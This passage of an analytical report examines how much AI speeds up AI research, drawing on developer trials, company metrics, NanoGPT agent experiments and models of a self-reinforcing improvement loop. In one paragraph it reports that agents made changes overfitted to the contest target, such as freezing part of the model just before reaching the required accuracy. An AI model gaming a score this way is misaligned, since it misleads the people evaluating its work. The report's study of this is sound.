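The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with other work, such as finding out why a training run failed. It could also be smaller, because someone has to check the code. If checking took 10 hours, the same work would take 78 hours instead of 68, and research would go only 1.3 times as fast as without AI.

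### Trials with individual developers

In early 2025, METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

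| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the new data, the returning developers appeared to work about 1.2 times as fast with AI. But METR considers the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble telling how long each task had taken.

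Most of these problems probably make AI look less useful than it was, since the trial lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR (2026) also tried a method that does not require anyone to give up AI. It used transcripts of coding sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 to estimate how much time AI agents saved. The estimates ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. They cover only tasks that people chose to use an agent for, so METR treats them as a loose upper limit on the true gain.

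### From more code to finished software

A study of a whole company can track gains from AI beyond the individual tasks measured in a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to its code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

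Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started. They removed company-wide trends by comparing against developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with experience. The company approached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

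By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. If people had kept producing as many themselves as before, total output would have risen tenfold. It only doubled, so AI replaced most of the code that people would otherwise have written.

The extra code also created more work for reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. They increasingly approved changes without comment, while automated tools did more of the checking. The company did not reverse or repair a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality did not decline, although design problems can take longer to appear than ordinary bugs.

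This company put no limit on the use of AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The gains were largest in newer projects and almost absent in old ones, which may matter for AI companies, where much of the code is recent.

Counting completed tasks instead of code changes gives a much smaller gain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the software company Faros AI collected on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Review took 91% longer, and the average pull request was about two and a half times as large. These teams may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI, so the data do not show how much of these differences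 AI caused.

Some of the missing gain could appear later, if developers are building larger products or learning to organise their work around AI. Much of the additional code may also have had little value. In AI research, the equivalent would be many extra experiments from which researchers learn little.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about their own use of AI than any outside study could observe. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and an index Anthropic introduced in September, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes.

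| Figure | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | The company |
| 8 times (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | The company |
| About 4 times (Anthropic, March 2026) | Output with the model Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 130 research staff, about themselves |
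| 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | A Claude model |
| 3.1 (OpenAI, August 2026) | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work | The company |
| "Research intern" (OpenAI, September 2026) | Ability to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days | The company |

None of these figures directly measures how much faster research has become. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before merging it. The company estimates that such checks would have caught about a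 third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, so automated review can partly relieve the bottleneck.

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sorted about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 into categories. One Claude model investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and another rated the result on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

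In February, less than 1% of the work had reached AL4. The rise to 26% by August may exaggerate how much changed, because work counts only once it moves from AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, to AL4. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised it to AL4. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

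In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If Claude's ratings of itself are accurate, the index is good evidence that the way people work has changed. But it measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still wait just as long for experiment results.

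OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure running time, which is an input to research. If an hour of agent time were worth a tenth as much as an hour of a researcher's time, the agents would add about 31% to the research workforce. The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute also measures an input. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

Some of OpenAI's other data measure research more directly. In August 2026, people who ran experiments ran more of them on average than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal, so AI may not have caused the increase. Researchers also asked colleagues for less technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours, which suggests that agents had removed a source of delay.

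The "research intern" still needs considerable help. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI thinks agents are speeding up research meaningfully but does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its individual measures.

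### Why people overestimate the gain

Anthropic's fourfold figure depends on people's ability to imagine their work without AI, which is hard. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, but their work had taken about a fifth longer with it. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

Another source of error is that AI changes which tasks people do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on this, so Claude did not free up four years for other work.

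Researchers can truthfully report a speed-up from AI that is much larger than the increase in the value of their output. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours a week on the usual work without AI, and 10 hours using AI to build charts and tools that would take 90 hours by hand. All of this would take 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher could report a threefold speed-up. But if the charts and tools are worth as much as 20 hours of the usual work, the week's output is worth 50 hours of that work instead of 40, a 1.25-fold increase.

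METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3. For value, the medians on three differently worded questions were between 1.4 and 2. On one of these questions, the median estimate was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR could examine public work from two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents do not represent technical workers in general.

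Smaller surveys inside AI companies have provided even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey behind one of the report's conclusions provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The later poll of 130 people was larger and asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value extra work if respondents took the wording literally. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4, though it finds the overall claim plausible.

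Self-reports could also be too low. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that people get used to AI tools and expect more from them. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it. These errors probably matter more as automation advances, but studies that compare beliefs with measurements have so far found overestimates.

### From faster people to better models

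Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the fourfold figure and argues that "productivity" can mean several different quantities. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* focuses on how much faster everyone at a company would have to work without AI for the company to achieve as much as it does now, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. A different measure is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which would count all the charts and tools in the example above.

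Redwood Research estimates this uplift at about 1.55 for Anthropic. This is a low-confidence guess based on conversations and general knowledge of the field. The estimate is close to the result of the earlier calculation, in which coding takes 40% of research time and becomes five times as fast.

Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Redwood assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to

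(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, researchers who work four times as fast improve algorithms about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress is then

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. The same formula shows how much of a gain in coding survives:

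| Step | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Coding | 5 times |
| All of a researcher's work, if coding was 40% of it | 1.5 times |
| Improvement of algorithms, with compute unchanged | 1.2 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.2 times |

The last two values are 1.24 and 1.16 before rounding. They describe the immediate effect, before new ideas become harder to find.

Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for the speed of researchers, so a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. If experiments and labour were strict complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, faster researchers would have no effect without more chips. But the formula may leave out some gains. AI that helps researchers choose better experiments gets more out of each chip, and AI that improves training data or the management of large runs could also speed up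 the remaining third of progress.

### What a trial inside an AI company would have to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. One is an experiment comparing people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others track how researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work has defects, and how companies divide spending between staff and compute. They recommend combining several measures because each is incomplete. For example, staff numbers could rise even as AI takes over more work, if the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

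Growth in algorithmic efficiency is probably the most relevant outcome for the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues include it among their measures, although better data and larger training runs can inflate it. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would track research progress more closely than the share of code AI wrote, but someone would have to decide what counts as an advance and who deserves the credit.

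A useful trial would have to compare findings that hold up in larger models, and both groups would need equal resources. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computation a day at customer prices. A team without agents should get the same amount to spend on experiments. Otherwise, the trial would measure the benefit of a bigger budget as well as the benefit of AI.

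Companies would also have to assign AI to whole teams rather than single tasks. METR's second trial had problems because people chose which tasks to submit and worked on several at once. Assigning AI by team would avoid much of this, but a company has far fewer teams than tasks, so the results would be less precise. The trial would also need to run for months, since some findings fail only when researchers try them at larger scale, and some defects appear only after the code is in use.

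Taking AI away from a research team for months would be expensive, and many researchers would object. METR suggests a cheaper option, which is to improve surveys by asking managers instead of individual researchers, and asking about value instead of speed. Epoch AI proposes asking about each kind of research task separately, using the list of tasks OpenAI used to classify its agents' work.

A company could also give some teams its newest model while others kept the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part. The trial would measure how much one improvement in AI adds to research, rather than the total uplift from AI. METR researchers consider this the most uncertain link in the loop. A company whose staff were four times as productive with AI as without it would have little feedback if each new model added only 1%. Feedback could be much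 stronger at a company where the next model raised that multiple from 1.5 to 2.

Such results would not automatically change what companies do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish many measures of automation, but neither has proposed a threshold at which it would limit the use of AI in its research.

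## What AI agents achieve when they do the research themselves

When AI only assists people, a company's research is still limited by how many people it has. Agents that do research alone could remove that limit. Their performance so far depends mainly on how open-ended the task is. The evidence of success is strongest when someone else sets the goal and a program can score every attempt, and weakest for whole projects without a clear score.

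### Optimisation with a clear score

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic does not give Claude's budget in time or money, so the human and Claude results can't be compared on an equal budget.

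Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. The rise from 3 to 52 is therefore more informative than 52 alone.

Gains are much smaller on code that experts have already optimised. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, collect several examples:

| System | What it improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
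| AlphaEvolve (Google, June 2025) | A program used in training Gemini models | 23% faster |
| TTT-Discover (January 2026) | A program used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Over 15% better than the best human version |
| autoresearch (Andrej Karpathy, March 2026) | Training of a small language model | About 11% |
| Two AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun | Training of a small language model | About 1.2% and 0.9% |

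Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. He had worked on the code himself without finding them.

Debugging is harder for agents than optimisation, even though it also has a clear test of success. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

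### The expenditure horizon

A speed-up alone does not show whether an agent was worth its cost, so METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, money spent on the agent achieves more than money spent on people, and above it, less.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure what AI agents achieve when they do research themselves. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) notes that contributors credited four of the recent records to AI agents.

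To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised these estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. Using both methods, METR estimated about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

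METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the model and the chips for experiments. After rerunning the agents' solutions many times to rule out lucky measurements, METR found a real gain of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Based on METR's estimate of the human cost, spending $10,000 on people's work instead would have produced a gain of about 4%.

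The horizon depends heavily on that estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents are worth using only for the first hundred dollars or so if human research is cheap, but they remain competitive for about as long as METR ran them if it is expensive. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because its estimate leaves out much of the background work. One contributor had spent around 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas, and he did not assign that time to any particular record.

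The agents also used chips wastefully. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, whereas the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. But cheaper experiments would not have extended the horizon much, because people could have matched Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement for about $3,750, even if the agent had found it for free. The agent would need to find more improvements to reach a much longer horizon.

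People needed about the same effort for each 1% improvement as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies that ideas did not get much harder to find (a difficulty parameter, β, of about zero). METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of people's hours are too rough to rule out a moderate increase in difficulty.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain such results by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot works quickly and cheaply but can only reach the lower branches. In AI research, the low apples are the improvements the agent can find, and a person can eventually find all of them.

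Let *h* be the share of improvements within the agent's reach, *x* the money spent on people and *y* the money spent on agents. If *a* and *b* are the rates at which people and agents find improvements, the share left to find is

h × e^(−ax − by) + (1−h) × e^(−ax)

The first term covers improvements that both people and the agent can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. In the following invented example, the agent can find 10% of the improvements. For each $1,000 spent, people find about 1% of all remaining improvements, while the agent finds about 18% of the remaining improvements that it is able to find.

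| Total spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone | Found by the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| $5,000 | 6.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| $10,000 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| $20,000 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| $50,000 | 10.0% | 39.3% | 40.4% |

The agent is ahead at first, but people catch up at about $8,500 of spending, the expenditure horizon. With a second $8,500, the agent would find only another 1.5% of the improvements, because it has already found most of those within its reach. Earlier work by people does not have this effect, since it removes easy and hard improvements in the same proportion.

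In this example, the best plan is to spend about $3,700 on the agent first and the rest on people. The agent's work would have cost about $5,400 if people had done it, so the agent saves about $1,700. That is far less than the horizon, which makes the horizon a poor measure of what an agent is worth to a company.

After the switch, people make proportional progress at the same rate as before, so the agent has raised the level once without changing the growth rate. The next jump requires a model that can get further, or better tools around the existing one. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar pattern in the problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, about six hundred remained, and he expected a few more to be solved with the next big advance in models.

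These jumps could become self-sustaining if the improvements that agents find increase the next model's reach. Suppose a new model extends the agents' reach by 10 points. If each extra point uncovers enough improvements to add 0.8 points to the following model's reach, the later gains are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points, and they eventually fade. If each point adds 1.2 points instead, the gains grow to 12, 14.4 and 17.3. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept.

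### Does NanoGPT fit the model?

The two older models that found little or nothing fit the idea of a strict limit on the improvements a model can reach, since they ran out almost at once. The newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, fit it less obviously. They kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain. A strict limit should eventually stop such gains.

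METR's runs stopped at about $10,000, which may have been too little spending to reveal a limit. In the invented example above, each doubling of spending between $1,000 and $16,000 adds 1.5 to 2.5 points, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady gain in noisy data, but the next doubling adds only 0.4. We therefore can't tell from METR's runs whether the newer agents were approaching a limit or would have kept finding improvements slowly. In either case, the agents would fall behind people, whose gains in these data rose in proportion to spending.

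*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a short note, makes a stronger claim, that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. The data fit this claim less well. On NanoGPT, Opus 4.8 cost up to $10,000 to achieve what people could have done for about $3,750. An agent that ran fewer experiments might have been cheaper, but this run is an example of what Cunningham considers rare, a task that an agent can do but at a higher cost than people.

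He also concludes in his note that if extra spending on agents soon stops being worth the money, a company will spend little on them even when the first few dollars are extremely valuable. For example, if 1% more spending on agents raises the value of their work by only 0.1%, a company that spends the optimal amount gets ten dollars of value for each dollar. Agents could therefore contribute a lot to research even if they account for a small share of spending.

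Cunningham and Shetty give a very loose estimate of what agents can add, putting it at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another, both as of March 2026. The 1.5% improvement that Opus 4.8 found on NanoGPT is worth about 24 hours of human work, or three working days. However, the starting code already included some AI contributions, which in the model leave less for the next agent to add.

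### Choosing the next step

Research also requires deciding what to try, and a program usually can't score that decision immediately. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

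Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% comes from moments Anthropic chose because the researcher was known to have made a poor choice, so it does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If both percentages applied to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to make poor choices about 68% of the time for it to win half of all comparisons. The second set also gives some reassurance that the Claude judge did not simply prefer proposals from other Claudes, since it would then have favoured them there too.

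A second opinion could still be valuable, but a researcher does not know in advance which moments are the detours. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would also give up many good choices.

Researchers have also tested AI on ideas for whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with people's ideas. An idea that looks promising can still fail when someone runs the experiments. Predicting which ideas will work is closer to what a research leader does, and Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI did this more accurately than experts in some situations.

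### Whole research projects

In its largest published experiment, Anthropic had agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was scored on a scale where 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

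At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost about $12,000. The agents got a far better result for a similar amount of money, although the comparison leaves out the researchers' compute and doesn't show what the researchers would have achieved with more time. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed and designed every experiment. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, as a company would need it to.

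The evidence is more limited for research that has no numerical score. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They call this result an early proof of concept. Workshops generally accept work at an earlier stage than the main conference does, and one accepted paper does not show how often the system produces something useful.

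Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses both in how agents chose what to pursue and in how they carried it out. If that is typical, giving agents better ideas would not be enough to make them independent researchers.

### From better scores to new methods

The NanoGPT agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, largely new combinations of the same few adjustments. The contest's maintainer reviewed the main changes for METR and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speed-up from GPT-5.5. He would have rejected several changes as too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the model just before training reached the required accuracy. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for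 other models.

People have found much more general improvements in the same contest. One is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the record by 21% in October 2024, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. A contest with a simple score can therefore produce a widely useful method, but none of the agents' changes is nearly as useful. Cunningham and Shetty cite several other benchmarks with a similar result. In one, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library.

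Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on sudden insight. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude now does this kind of work well. The later NanoGPT records support this. Since January 2025, contributors have cut training time by 57% through many small changes, none of which contributed more than 8%.

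The longer history supports the other side, since the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Agents that only made small improvements would have missed most of that progress. Small changes also seem to take little work mainly when someone has already invented the method. METR estimates that, for each 1% gain on NanoGPT, original improvements took people about eight times as much work as ones copied from elsewhere.

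Chen and colleagues find in a survey that AI improves itself most where a formal check can confirm the result, and least where it has to rely on its own assessment. They regard choosing a research direction as the hardest case. If they are right, higher scores on optimisation tasks would be little evidence that agents can find new directions.

Agents have nevertheless begun to make changes that go beyond adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 measured where each training step lost time and rewrote the program's data loading. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the changes. It was good engineering rather than a new learning method, but also a general improvement that people had not made.

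So far, agents' success on scored tasks has carried over only weakly to developing new methods. But it does show that agents can make a growing number of small improvements at low cost, which could speed up research even if people keep making the larger discoveries. Testing these improvements on larger models and in other training programs would show how much of the gain remains outside the original task.

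## Adding up the loop

Each small improvement that an agent finds makes the next model slightly cheaper or slightly better, and that model can then find a little more. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much of each gain remains after a full loop.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate this by multiplying elasticities. If 1% better algorithms raised capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raised research effort by 0.4%, then 1% better algorithms would raise research effort by 0.2%. An analyst who knows these responses does not need a theory of how people, agents and chips work together. For the whole loop, progress accelerates by itself if

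return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

This rearranges the earlier condition that the direct path from existing methods to new ones and the path through AI add up to more than 1. In the simple model of full automation, the two responses multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to *r* > 1.

### A first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they assume efficiency and research effort both triple every year. To measure how capability responds to efficiency, they use the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute, which is about 6.5. At that slope, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same.

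Nobody has measured how strongly research effort responds to capability, so the paper calculates how strong the response would have to be. Each additional ECI point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research about 15% more productive.

The best available comparison is the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in early 2026. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point.

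The gap between 9% and 15% per index point is larger than it looks because the gains compound. When efficiency triples, the index rises by about 7 points, which at 9% per point raises research effort about 1.9-fold. But in this calibration, tripling efficiency takes a threefold rise in research effort, so people and chips have to supply the rest. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold.

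### Testing the numbers

The fourfold figure is generous because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also covers only staff output, while research effort includes experiments too. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling staff output multiplies the total by only about 1.6.

The models also don't match, because staff were judging Mythos Preview but the 16-point increase ends at Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored 20 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the gain would be 7% per point instead of 9%. The starting point matters less, since the gain would rise only to about 10% per point if AI slowed people down in early 2025 as much as METR's first trial found.

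The return to research is a more serious uncertainty. The next table shows the strength of the loop for three values of this return, all within the range that growth in staff and compute implies.

| Gain in research over 16 ECI points | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.6 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all of research effort | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Twofold, for all of research effort | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
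| Fourfold, for staff only | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

With *r* at 2, the generous figure passes the threshold. But an *r* that high corresponds to efficiency growing tenfold a year, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 6.5. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency also grew tenfold a year, the index should rise by about 25 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Threefold growth in efficiency implies about 17 points a year, which fits much better. Anyone who accepts the higher rate of algorithmic progress should therefore also assume that capability responds less to efficiency, and the two changes largely cancel out.

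The index's arbitrary scale does not affect the result. If Epoch doubled every gap between models, the 6.5 would become 13 and the 16 points would become 32, but the strength of the loop would stay the same.

The 6.5 also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more training compute does. If many algorithms help only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a software loop on fixed hardware would be weaker than the table shows.

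Two of the economists describe the calibration in their note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is fair, because although most plausible inputs put the loop well below 1 on average since early 2025, the average can hide a recent change.

### Why the response may be rising

Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 12 of the 16 points, and from 1.5 to 4 over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but it would be about 3% per point over the first 12 and 28% over the last four, far above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is likely to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 could do any research.

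They also suggest using company accounts to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability. A more capable model is worth extra copies of a weaker one. Based on a 2023 study of the trade-off between training and inference, one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. If a company divides its budget well, the response equals this value multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents.

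At a 10% share, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%. If a point is worth 30% more compute, reaching the threshold would take a share of about 51%. If a point is worth 15%, even spending the entire research budget on agents would fall just short. No company publishes the share, but the 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute suggests that the response rose steeply in the first half of 2026, though from close to zero.

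METR's survey of technical workers gives less reason to expect the response to rise. By the median estimates, the value of AI's help rose 54% in the year to March 2026 and will rise another 25% in the year after. If capabilities gain the same number of points in both years, the response would be falling. But the 25% is a forecast, and respondents who expect little change may have failed to imagine how their tools could improve.

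The calibration leaves out a second loop. When models need less compute to run, a company can run more agents, and these can also look for ways to reduce that compute further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the main one, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. They think the second loop is weak at present. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the gains from spending more on agents fell off much faster than those from spending more on people, so cheaper agents would have added little.

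### Accelerations that stay partial

Because the loop needs only narrow capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in which efficiency and the skills useful for research improve ever faster while most other skills do not. This could happen if training on easily scored problems produces excellent optimisers but progress in other skills depends on data that companies can't generate.

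Whether broad skills also accelerate depends on how the benefit they get from better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the direct path and the loop through AI add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens its effect on broad skills by 0.3%, the total for those skills is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so they would keep improving, but at a declining rate.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that this weakening is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. That is weak evidence about broad skills, since the index consists of benchmarks with clear scores. They do think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and help chemists find new materials, while progress stays slow in work that is harder to check. Narrow progress could also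 lead to broad progress. An AI system working to improve benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

Acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the process of building a model. In the earlier example, training has two necessary steps that start out using equal amounts of compute. At first, making one of them 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once AI has made that step nine times as efficient, it uses a tenth of the compute training still needs, and another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by 0.1%. The loop is then a fifth as strong, so a loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would have fallen to 0.3.

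The gain from such a growth spurt depends on how the compute was divided at the start. If it was split equally between the step that AI can improve and the rest, overall efficiency can at most double. If the step that AI can improve used 90%, efficiency could rise tenfold before the spurt ended, which is about two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate. A step may also have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can only become twice as fast, no matter how good the AI rewriting it is.

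Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are very likely, since AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check. From inside a company, the start of a spurt would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. The best early warning would be data on where AI is improving the training process and how much compute the other parts use.

### Revenue pays for chips

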